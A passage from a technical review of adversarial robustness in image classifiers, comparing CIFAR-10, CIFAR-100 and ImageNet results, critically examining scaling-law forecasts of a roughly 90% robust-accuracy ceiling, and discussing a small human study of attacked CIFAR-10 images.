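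| Rebuffi and colleagues, 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% | 0.73 | 63.56% | 34.64% | 0.54 | 29.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% | 0.76 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 0.57 | 28.0 |

(All but the first row use a WRN-70-16.)

Robust accuracy rose by about 15 points on each dataset between the first row and the last, while the gap between them hardly changed. About half of the gap in the last row exists because the CIFAR-100 network recognises fewer pictures even without an attack. If it matched the CIFAR-10 network's ratio of robust to clean accuracy, 0.76, its robust accuracy would be 57%, which is still 14 points lower. The other 14 points come from losing a larger share of the recognised pictures under attack.

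On ImageNet, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy is 0.76 for the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues and 0.85 for the largest AdvXL network, compared with 0.79 for the CIFAR-10 record holder. ImageNet looks easier only because its perturbation budget is half as large, at 4/255 instead of 8/255. The ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues has a ratio of 0.74 at 4/255 but 0.40 at 8/255, and briefly retraining it for the larger budget helped little. At equal budgets, networks trained on ImageNet alone probably do no better than those trained on CIFAR-100.

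The ratio of robust to clean accuracy can mislead in other ways. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a perfect ratio of 1. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is eight points higher than the record holder's and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower, yet its ratio is only 0.50.

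The ratio also leaves out the clean accuracy that a network loses through adversarial training. Bunzel reports that an ordinary WRN-28-10 gets 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The adversarially trained versions from Wang and colleagues get 92.44% and 72.58%, losses of 3.6 and 8.2 points, even with millions of generated training images.

### Fewer pictures per class

CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training images per class as CIFAR-100 (5,000 versus 500). Uesato and colleagues tested nearly the same range within CIFAR-10, and their score rose 23 points when they went from 400 to 3,600 labelled images per class. That gain is almost as large as the gap in scores between the two datasets.

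Removing pictures from every CIFAR-10 class probably overstates how much having fewer pictures per class lowers CIFAR-100 scores. It also reduced the total from 36,000 pictures to 4,000, whereas CIFAR-100 has 50,000. If robust training mainly teaches a network to keep its predictions stable around natural pictures, as Uesato and colleagues argue, then pictures of other classes should help too.

CIFAR-100 has only 500 real images per class, but generated images can increase that number. The record-holding CIFAR-100 model was trained with 500,000 generated images per class, 100 times the number of real ones in CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is still 14.5 points lower than that of the same architecture trained only on CIFAR-10's real images. Either the number of images isn't the main problem, or generated images are a poor substitute when the generator has seen so few real ones from each class.

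Results on TinyImageNet, which also has 500 training pictures per class, give some evidence for the second possibility. Wang and colleagues' generated pictures added about eight points more when the generator was trained on all of ImageNet than when it was trained on TinyImageNet alone. But training on all of ImageNet gave the generator both more pictures of each class and 800 other classes, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered.

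An ordinary classifier usually has to label real pictures from outside the dataset, and it makes more mistakes on CIFAR-100. A WRN-28-10 with 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100 would get about a fifth of the labels wrong, compared with 4% on CIFAR-10. Uesato and colleagues saw little harm on CIFAR-10 until about a fifth of the labels were wrong. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019), however, identifies label quality as the main limit on what unlabelled pictures can add. On either view, the error rate on CIFAR-100 is high enough that bad labels would start to matter. Gowal and colleagues gained 8.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on CIFAR-100 by adding real outside pictures.

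### More classes, and closer ones

The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, one of which consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman. To classify an image of a boy correctly, a network must give "boy" a higher score than each of the other 99 classes. An attack succeeds if even one of them overtakes "boy", and the four similar classes are the most likely to do so.

Suppose an attack can erase the correct class's lead over any one similar class on 5% of pictures. With one similar class, the network loses 5% of its pictures. With four, it loses 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, if the vulnerable pictures for each class are independent. If the network's margins shrink slightly, so that 7% of pictures are vulnerable for each similar class, the loss rises by 2 points with one similar class and by 6.7 points, to 25.2%, with four. With real classes, the vulnerable pictures are not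 independent. If they were the same for all four classes, the loss would be no larger than with one, so the true loss lies somewhere in between.

Early experiments with subsets of classes are consistent with this. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained ordinary networks on growing sets of classes from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and robustness tended to fall as classes were added. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) did the same on MNIST, once with every available image, so that no class lost images as others were added, and once with the total fixed at 10,000. Robustness to a one-step attack fell in both versions, so having fewer images per class can't be the whole reason. But both papers used ordinary networks and fairly weak attacks, and each added class also changed the test set.

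In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained ResNet-18s on the same CIFAR-10 images, grouped under between 2 and 10 labels. A two-label network might learn only "dog" and "other", while a four-label network also learns two of the other classes separately. They scored every network on the same task, telling the target class from everything else, so mistaking a cat for a truck didn't count as an error. They repeated this for 20 random orderings of the classes, using an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change to each image.

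Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Cutting the labels from ten to six made little difference, but cutting them to four or two raised robust accuracy much more. With ordinary training and no attack, extra labels slightly improved accuracy on the same task. The drop is therefore specific to robust training, though part of it may arise because the two-label network trains on exactly the tested task, while the ten-label network also has to resist attacks that the test doesn't include.

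Qian and colleagues also built a ten-class classifier out of ten separate two-class networks. At 8/255, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.2% to 44.4%, and a ResNet-50's from 43.9% to 44.7%. The combined classifier has ten times as many weights and wasn't tested with AutoAttack. Even if the whole gain is real, its size of about one point suggests that training on ten classes at once lowers robust accuracy only slightly. The loss could be larger with a hundred classes, but these experiments don't show whether it is.

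The evidence on label detail is mixed. *Feature Averaging* (2024) trained ResNet-18s on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either 2 or 10 labels, tested both on the same two-class task, and found the ten-label networks more robust. Its networks apparently had standard rather than adversarial training, which could explain the disagreement, since detailed labels may help a network trained that way learn better features. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, also covers work that attributes vulnerability to coarse labels.

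CIFAR-100 would allow a cleaner test because its 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. Researchers could train one network on the 20 superclass labels and another on all 100 labels, then test both on the same images, scoring only whether they pick the right superclass. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the superclasses, but to study which classes are most vulnerable. Tsipras and colleagues merged ImageNet classes in a similar way, combining 118 of them into "Dog", but they did so to make the problem manageable and didn't measure how much the merging helped.

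### Overlapping classes and doubtful labels

An attacker might also be able to alter images from similar classes into the same picture, which would force errors on every classifier. More classes could make this worse. If any two of three images from different classes can be altered into the same picture, but all three cannot, the best classifier can be right half the time on each. If all three can be altered into the same picture, it can be right only a third of the time on average.

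Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, calculated this unavoidable error for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change. On CIFAR-10's training pictures, the error is zero at a length of 2, which is more than the length of about 1.7 produced by changing every value by 8/255. At a length of 3, they found 3 million overlaps among three classes and 10 million among four, but including these didn't raise their bound on the error. Including larger overlaps made no difference on CIFAR-100 either.

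With perturbations of length 4, only a few pairs of CIFAR-10 classes conflict much, mainly bird and deer, bird and frog, and deer and frog. Dai and colleagues don't single out cats and dogs, so similarity in meaning is evidently different from similarity in pixels. The similar classes of CIFAR-100 cause problems in what networks learn, but there is no sign that their images are too close together to separate.

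Dai and colleagues also found that TRADES had about 60% error on a three-class version of CIFAR-10, at a budget where the best possible error is near zero. Earlier work on two classes had found a much smaller gap, and Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that robust training falls further short when there are more classes. But random guessing among three classes gives 67% error, so training had nearly failed. Their budgets were also at least twice the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for this kind of attack, so the result may not hold at normal budgets.

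Doubtful labels in the test set can't explain much of the gap. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison agrees with 96.08% of CIFAR-100's labels, so unpredictable labels can account for at most about four points. Adversarial training may add some label noise, because an attacked image keeps its label even if the label no longer fits. This noise is plausibly worse when classes look more alike, but that is a conjecture.

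### Resolution

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so resolution can help explain only ImageNet's lower scores. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) explains why larger images might be easier to attack. A neuron connected to all d values of an image usually starts training with weights of about 1/√d, which keeps the size of its output steady as d grows. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in its most harmful direction changes the output by about d × ε/√d, or ε√d. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies d by 64 and the change in output by 8.

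To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with the same number of weights at each size. With little or no adversarial training, vulnerability grew in line with √d. With stronger adversarial training, the effect shrank and then disappeared. A network can undo the enlargement by averaging each block of copied pixels, because an attacker can't shift that average by more than ε. The researchers also shrank high-resolution pictures from a 12-class subset of ImageNet, and adversarial training gave better results on the originals than on the shrunken copies. Their attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of 8/255, so these effects may differ in size on the standard benchmarks.

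Shrinking any image by averaging its pixels never increases the L-infinity size of a perturbation. The best possible robust classifier for large images is therefore at least as good as the best one for shrunken versions of them, so higher resolution can make robust training harder but can't lower the ceiling on robust accuracy.

Newer experiments confirm that higher resolution makes attacks easier in practice. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), ResNet-18s trained to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side were more vulnerable at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, saw the same trend across many architectures, including some with added robustness. They leave open whether the data or the networks cause it. However,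 Singh and colleagues' ImageNet network scored slightly higher when tested on larger images with perturbations of up to 4/255. The evidence that higher resolution makes well-trained robust networks more vulnerable is weak.

### Tuning effort

Bunzel counts 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 list, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet, so researchers have had more practice on CIFAR-10. Since 2020, the best WRN-34-10 trained without extra images has improved by 3.7 points on CIFAR-100, from 28.86% to 32.52%, but by only 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, which suggests CIFAR-100 had more easy gains left. The CIFAR-10 record has also risen by three points since Wang and colleagues' result, and no CIFAR-100 network on the list uses the larger recipe behind that rise. A similar gain would bring the best CIFAR-100 score to about 46%. Less research on CIFAR-100 could therefore explain a few points of the gap,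 but the gap is still 26 to 30 points in the first table, where each comparison uses the same team and architecture.

The causes of the 28-point gap with the best experimental support are fewer real images per class and a larger number of classes. The shortage of images has the larger measured effects, partly because it also weakens the generator. Experiments on class count have tested no more than ten classes, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap each cause explains.

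## Scaling-law forecasts of a ceiling

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss or accuracy from its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. Researchers train many networks of different sizes, fit a formula to the results, and use it to forecast what would happen at larger scales than anyone has tried. Two teams have done this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One forecasts that robust accuracy will keep rising very slowly, and the other that it will level off near 90%.

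Most of that disagreement comes from the type of formula. A formula that treats accuracy as a power of compute has no upper limit, whatever results it is fitted to. One that treats the loss as a constant plus terms that shrink as networks grow assumes a ceiling, and the results mainly determine how high it is.

### A power law with no ceiling

Debenedetti and colleagues sorted the 320 networks from their grid experiment into 19 bins by training compute, measured in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations), and kept the best AutoAttack score in each bin. They then fitted a power law to those scores:

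$$\text{accuracy}=C\times\text{FLOPs}^{\alpha}$$

They got C = 50.86 and α = 0.01. This C matches their scores only if FLOPs in the formula are measured in trillions. The fit has an R² of 0.76, so it explains about three quarters of the variation in the best scores.

With α = 0.01, doubling compute multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, or about 1.007. A network at 71% accuracy, the record when the paper came out, would gain about half a percentage point. Reaching 90% would require multiplying accuracy by 90/71, or about 1.27, and therefore compute by (90/71)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁰.

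The estimate that going from 71% to 90% takes 2 × 10¹⁰ times the compute is very sensitive to rounding. An exponent that rounds to 0.01 could be between 0.005 and 0.015. At 0.015, the increase takes about 7 million times the compute, and at 0.005 it takes about 4 × 10²⁰ times. Reaching 90% through compute alone looks hopeless in either case, but the estimate has little meaning beyond that.

The formula must also fail at some point, because it predicts more than 100% accuracy at about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ times the compute needed for 71%. It has no ceiling whatever results it is fitted to, so it can't be evidence against one. The 71% figure is itself an extrapolation, since none of the 320 networks scored above 60.14%.

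### The runs behind the 90% forecast

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on seven sets of generated images. Five sets came from EDM, the diffusion model that Wang and colleagues used, with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps. Their FID ranges from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.82 for the best. The other two sets came from newer generators, PFGM++ (FID 1.76) and Discriminator Guidance (FID 1.65). Four of the sets have up to 100 million images, and the other three have up to 30 million. Each network was trained on several amounts of each set, for a total of more than 230 training runs. The networks saw almost every image only once, so longer runs used more new images.

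They also measured the compute. If N is the number of weights and D the number of training images, then

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7{,}822\,N D$$

The usual rule for language models uses 6 instead of 7,822. The number is larger here for two reasons. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, so one forward pass takes about 290 operations per weight, and an adversarial training step takes as much compute as 27 forward passes. The rule is within 1% of the measured compute for every run. By this rule, nearly all the runs used between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

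Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

The term with N is the part of the loss that shrinks as the network grows. With the fitted α of 0.24, doubling the number of weights shrinks it by about 15%. The term with D is the part that shrinks with more images, and with β = 0.23, doubling their number shrinks it by almost as much. E′ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become.

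The primes mark the constants that depend on image quality:

$$B'=B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The fit gives A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Worse images raise the irreducible loss because ε is positive, and they also reduce the benefit of adding more images because ζ is negative. At an FID of 0, meaning the images have the same measured statistics as real ones, B′ equals B and E′ equals E.

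To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues drew a straight line through the results for their best images:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

A fall of 0.01 in the loss therefore corresponds to a gain of 0.75 points in accuracy. The line fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but it can't hold all the way down to a loss of zero, where it would give 126% accuracy. These accuracies are for the PGD attack, which typically gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack.

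The record network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.75. The formula gives it a loss of 0.06 for limited size, 0.07 for limited data and 0.56 for the irreducible loss. With less rounding, these total 0.70, which converts to 73.5% accuracy under PGD. The network's AutoAttack score of 73.71% corresponds to roughly 74.7% under PGD, so the prediction is about a point too low. The gap could come from rounding in the published constants or from the real CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues mixed into this network's training.

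### Three fits and their floors

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their results in three ways. The simplest, which they call Approach 1, is an envelope fit. They found the lowest loss any network reached at each compute budget and fitted a power law to those points. They had to fit each set of images separately, and the power law has no term for irreducible loss.

Approach 2 fits the additive formula above in two steps. The first step fits A, B, E, α and β to 28 of the 40 runs that used the images with an FID of 1.65. It leaves out the small networks trained on more than 10 million images, which were underfitting. The second step holds those five constants fixed and uses three other sets of images to fit ζ and ε. Including the omitted runs raises E only from 0.48 to 0.49.

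The additive formula fits poorly when the worst images are included, so Approach 3 adds a bottleneck:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\times\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E'$$

As D grows, B/D approaches zero but the FID term next to it remains, so adding more images of the same quality eventually stops helping. This happens sooner if the images are poor. This version fits all seven sets.

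The table gives the three forecasts at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the record network's compute. The accuracies in brackets come from the straight-line conversion.

| Fit | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs, FID 1.76 | E′ at FID 1.76 | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs, FID 0 | E at FID 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 (88%) | none | no forecast | none |
| Additive | 0.61 (80%) | 0.56 (84%) | 0.53 (86%) | 0.48 (90%) |
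| Bottleneck | 0.63 (79%) | 0.55 (85%) | 0.56 (84%) | 0.52 (87%) |

These results differ in ways that matter for a ceiling, although Bartoldson and colleagues see them as similar. With the same images and compute, the envelope fit forecasts 88% and the other two forecast 79% or 80%. The envelope fit's loss of 0.50 is below the additive fit's irreducible loss of 0.56. All three fits use results from the same experiments, so the gap of eight or nine points comes mostly from the choice of formula.

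E′ also understates the lowest loss possible under the bottleneck fit. At an FID of 1.76, the leftover quality term adds about 0.07, so the loss can't fall below roughly 0.62, which limits accuracy to about 79%. If that is right, the record network is only about five points below the best accuracy its training method could reach with images of that quality.

### Compute-optimal training

The laws have a more immediate use than forecasting a ceiling. For a fixed compute budget, N × D is fixed too, so a larger network has to train on fewer images. Minimising the additive formula under that constraint gives the best network size N* and the best number of images D*:

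$$N^{*}=G\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7{,}822}\right)^{a},\qquad D^{*}=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7{,}822}\right)^{b}$$

Here a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β), and G depends on A, B′, α and β. The fit gives a = 0.48 and b = 0.52, so with ten times the compute, the optimal network is about 3.0 times as large and is trained on 3.3 times as many images. The envelope fit gives a = 0.56 with good images but 0.73 with the worst ones. When images are poor, it makes more sense to use additional compute for a larger network.

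All three fits imply that Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, the WideResNet with the best score before 2024, was too large for its compute budget and trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WRN-82-8 with the same compute. It has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, which left enough compute for more than three times as many images. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Once trained, it also takes less than a third as much compute to run. Halving a network from its optimal size raises the training compute needed for the same loss by only about 10%.

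They then set the record of 73.71% with a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique. By their compute rule, training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly seven times as much as the WRN-70-16. The additive fit had also accurately predicted losses earlier for two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it.

These results are good evidence that the law predicts well near the data it was fitted to, and that earlier teams had divided their compute badly, but they provide almost no evidence about the ceiling. The irreducible loss, E′, does not appear in the formulas for N* and D*, so the recommended network size would be the same if E′ were half as large. The record run also used only about six times the compute of the largest run behind the additive fit, and when extrapolating that far, an error in E′ has little effect on the prediction.

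### The 90% plateau and 10³⁰ FLOPs

The 90% plateau comes from the additive fit at an FID of 0. With unlimited compute and unlimited perfect images, the fit predicts a loss of 0.48, which converts to 89.8%. No generator produces perfect images, and at an FID of 1.76 the same fit levels off at about 84%. The remaining six points depend on extrapolating the effect of image quality to images better than any in the experiments.

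Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at 90.46% in a small study of their own, would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 700 million times what the record network used. They estimate that 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do it. Under the formulas for N* and D*, this computation would go to training a network with two or three trillion weights on roughly 50 trillion CIFAR-sized images.

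The estimate is hard to interpret because the published constants put the plateau slightly below 90.46% and give 88.7% at 10³⁰ FLOPs. Matching human performance can therefore only mean coming close to it, and the compute required depends enormously on how close. The table uses the published constants and assumes perfect images.

| Robust accuracy under PGD | Compute needed, in FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10²² |
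| 85% | 10²⁴ |
| 88% | 10²⁸ |
| 89% | 10³¹ |
| 89.5% | 10³⁵ |

The compute estimates rise steeply because halving the distance to the plateau takes about 370 times the compute. Setting the target one point below the plateau instead of half a point below cuts the estimate by that same factor, so 10³⁰ is better read as "far out of reach" than as a measurement.

According to the scaling law, better images are a more promising route than more compute. With the record network's compute, perfect images would raise the predicted accuracy from 73.5% to about 78%. With existing images, the same gain would take about a hundred times as much compute.

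### How much do the data say about the floor?

The experiments cover three orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast extends more than nine orders beyond that range. Language-model research shows that a fitted floor can be unreliable even over far shorter extrapolations.

In the 2022 Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β to more than 400 language models. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the results from a published plot and refitted the formula. Their estimate of the irreducible loss, E, was 1.8172 instead of 1.6934, and their estimate of β was 0.3658 instead of 0.2849. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, which also made the reported confidence intervals about fifty times too narrow. Rounding β to 0.28 in the original paper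 also noticeably biased predictions.

Bartoldson and colleagues largely followed Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting procedure, but their program did not necessarily have the same fault. They list their constants without error bars. If their floor were also 7% too low, the plateau would drop from 89.8% to about 87%.

The advice on how to divide compute held up much better. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit agrees with the two other methods in the original study, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust. Similarly, the experiments on CIFAR-10 confirmed the advice on network size but did not test the floor.

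Even when the fitting program works properly, many fits may match the data well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for every fit to four published sets of language-model results that was at least as good as the standard procedure's. They then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute. The estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 on one set of results and 146 on another. Some of that spread came from imperfect optimisation, but on artificial data they found two fits within 1% of the best possible whose estimates differed by a factor of 75.

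This happens because smaller exponents can offset a lower floor. Over a limited range, a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor can look almost the same as one that falls faster towards a higher floor. The table compares the additive fit for perfect images, whose floor is 0.48, with an alternative whose floor is 0.40. The alternative's exponent is set so that the two curves agree at both ends of the experiments' range.

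| Compute in FLOPs | Accuracy, floor 0.48 | Accuracy, floor 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| 8 × 10¹⁸ | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 10²³ | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| 10³⁰ | 88.7% | 93.1% |
| unlimited | 89.8% | 95.8% |

Within the range of the experiments, the curves differ by at most 0.4 points. For comparison, Gowal and colleagues' ten repeats of one training run had a spread of 0.23 points. Beyond the experiments, the curve with the lower floor levels off six points higher and passes the human estimate at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. At 70 times the record network's compute, the curves would still differ by little more than a point.

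Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size and image count separately, which constrains their fit more than a single curve would, and their many runs average out some of the noise. The comparison therefore doesn't show that their data allow a floor of 0.40. But the plateau moves by three points in their own bottleneck fit, which uses a different formula and has a floor of 0.52. The near match between 89.8% and the human estimate of 90.46% is therefore weaker support for the forecast than it seems.

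### Image quality, breaks and new recipes

FID is a doubtful basis for the most optimistic part of the forecast. A program that copied the CIFAR-10 training images would have an FID of almost 0 but add no new data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the images with the better FID did not always produce the more robust network. A future generator with an FID near 0 could therefore improve robustness by less than the forecast, or by more.

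The exponents might also change. Some researchers fit "broken" scaling laws, in which the slope changes at one or more points as networks grow. Results from before a break may not reveal it, so a smooth fit over a thousandfold range can't rule out a break in the next nine orders of magnitude. A break could speed up or slow down progress.

Prach and Lampert suggest an S-shaped curve instead. Their certified accuracy results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together look like parts of one. On this curve, accuracy starts near chance, rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data and then flattens as it approaches 100%. Their intuition for the middle part is that a prediction may depend only on the few training images closest to the test image. The chance that the nth training image is one of those few is then proportional to 1/n. Adding up 1/n gives roughly the logarithm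 of n, so each doubling helps about equally.

On CIFAR-10 they saw only the rising part of the curve, and the only limit they assume is 100%. They use an attack budget much smaller than 8/255 and a different kind of network, so the curve can't replace Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast. But the curve does show that robust accuracy can level off without an irreducible loss.

A scaling law also describes one training recipe, and new recipes can change its constants. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted their power law to a grid of networks, the largest of which used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 used five times as much, for which the power law predicts an increase from 60.1% to about 61.1%. WRN-70-16 had already scored 70.69% when the power law was published, because it trained on more and better generated images. A later law by Bartoldson and colleagues accounts for the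 number and quality of the images, but not for the architecture, the loss or the way the classifier uses the generator. Bartoldson and colleagues list vision transformers and ImageNet as tests still to be done.

### Scaling studies since 2024

No one appears to have refitted the CIFAR-10 scaling law with larger runs, newer generators or other architectures. Recent scaling studies measure other kinds of robustness, and they mostly confirm how much forecasts depend on the formula being fitted.

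Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks put no limit on the size of the change and didn't use the model's gradients. They included geometric masks over the picture, added objects, noise and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate, meaning the share of correctly classified images that the attack changed to a wrong answer, followed

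$$\text{success rate}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

The success rate fell by about 3.2 points with ten times as many training images and by 13.4 points with a model ten times as large. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap. The formula has no floor and predicts a negative success rate above about 4 × 10¹⁷ images. It is also far off for some models. For DINOv2-G, a large model trained on about 142 million carefully selected images, it predicts a success rate of 30%, but the actual rate is 10.3%. Data quality and model size evidently matter more than the number of images alone.

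*LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with certified robustness to billions of weights. Without generated images, larger networks kept gaining clean accuracy, but their certified accuracy fell because of robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas can't predict this fall, because their terms for network size only shrink as N grows. That assumption is reasonable when each image appears only once in training, as in their experiments, but the formulas shouldn't be used for networks trained many times on the same images.

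None of these laws includes compute used after training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that models can become more robust by using more compute on each input, if their training lets them use it to follow security instructions. Its experiments mostly used small vision-language models, and it found that extra compute that helps on ordinary inputs doesn't necessarily help under attack.

Work on language models has adopted a better way to check forecasts. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training models of different sizes need to cut an attack's success rate to 10%. A law fitted without the largest size gave a 95% prediction interval that contained the results for that size. This forecast of the compute needed could be checked because the models had actually reached the target. The equivalent for CIFAR-10 would be to forecast the compute needed for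 76% or 78% robust accuracy and then train the network. That would test the law's slope at a feasible scale, but it would reveal little about a ceiling more than ten points higher.

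## How people classify the same attacked images

The scaling-law forecast doesn't explain why robust accuracy would plateau near 90%. To look for a reason, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their record-setting network. People couldn't recognize the original class in many of them either.

### The 2,629 images

AutoAttack defeats the record network on 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629, with no time limit. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

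The average person labelled about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64%, and GPT-4 labelled 1,160, or 44%. To get a score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack. That gives 7,371 + 1,675 = 9,046 correct out of 10,000, or 90.46%. The same method gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

Some of the attacked images were hard to begin with, although Bartoldson and colleagues attribute people's error rate of roughly 10% to the attack. The network mislabels 632 of these images even when they are unaltered. People's accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones, so they must have labelled about 89% of the unaltered ones correctly. The average person would therefore have made roughly 300 of the about 950 errors without any attack. The attack added about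 650 errors, or 6.5 of the 9.5 points that people lost.

### Which images count as invalid

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer visibly shows its original class. They count an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. A single correct label with low confidence isn't enough, because it could be a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 of the images are valid and 727 are invalid.

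For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. These images are called "deceptive". One example is a horse that now looks like a dog. The other invalid images are ambiguous and show no clear object.

| Images counted | Number | Network correct | Average person correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| valid only | 9,273 | 79.49% | 96.46% |

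Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the network remains 17 points behind people. The human score had to rise because the rule removes images that people mostly got wrong.

The rule can err in both directions. If an image looks equally like a dog and a horse, and each of the four raters picks between them at random, at least two will choose the original class 69% of the time, and the image will count as valid. On the other hand, the rule doesn't check whether people recognised the unaltered version, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack.

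### How far to trust 90.46%

Three of the researchers classified the images, knowing they had been attacked. The web page showed them a running score, so they could learn from their mistakes. Three raters are too few to tell how much the result would vary from person to person. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the study as small and have put some of the images in a public quiz so that others can add to the evidence.

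Nobody showed people the attacked versions of the other 7,371 images, so the estimate assumes that people would label them all correctly, which can only raise the human score. The estimate would fall to 89.0% if people mislabelled 2% of these images and to 86.8% if they mislabelled 5%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe 90.46% as an upper bound on average human performance.

The comparison also favours people because the attack targeted the network. An attack usually does less damage to a classifier it wasn't designed for, as Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. GPT-4's 85.31% is higher than the record network's score for the same reason. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that these results don't mean GPT-4 or people are more robust than the network.

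The human figure is very close to the 89.8% plateau from the scaling law, but the two numbers measure different things. The plateau is a forecast for networks trained on unlimited perfect images, each tested on attacks designed against it. People were instead shown images designed to fool one network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Attacking a network near the plateau would produce different images, and nobody knows how many of those would be invalid.

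The match also depends on which human figure one uses. If only the 727 invalid images are unavoidable errors, the limit is 92.7% instead of 90.46%. The match therefore confirms neither number, but the invalid images are still evidence that a classifier labeling images as people do would score below 100%.

### Other experiments on people and neurons

Earlier researchers had asked whether attacks on networks affect people at all. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) showed people attacked images very briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes. Both studies attacked mostly ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and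 DiCarlo, 2023) compared attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured the responses of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex.

| Study | Subjects | Viewing time | Budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 people | 63 or 71 ms | 32/255 | more errors than with a flipped perturbation |
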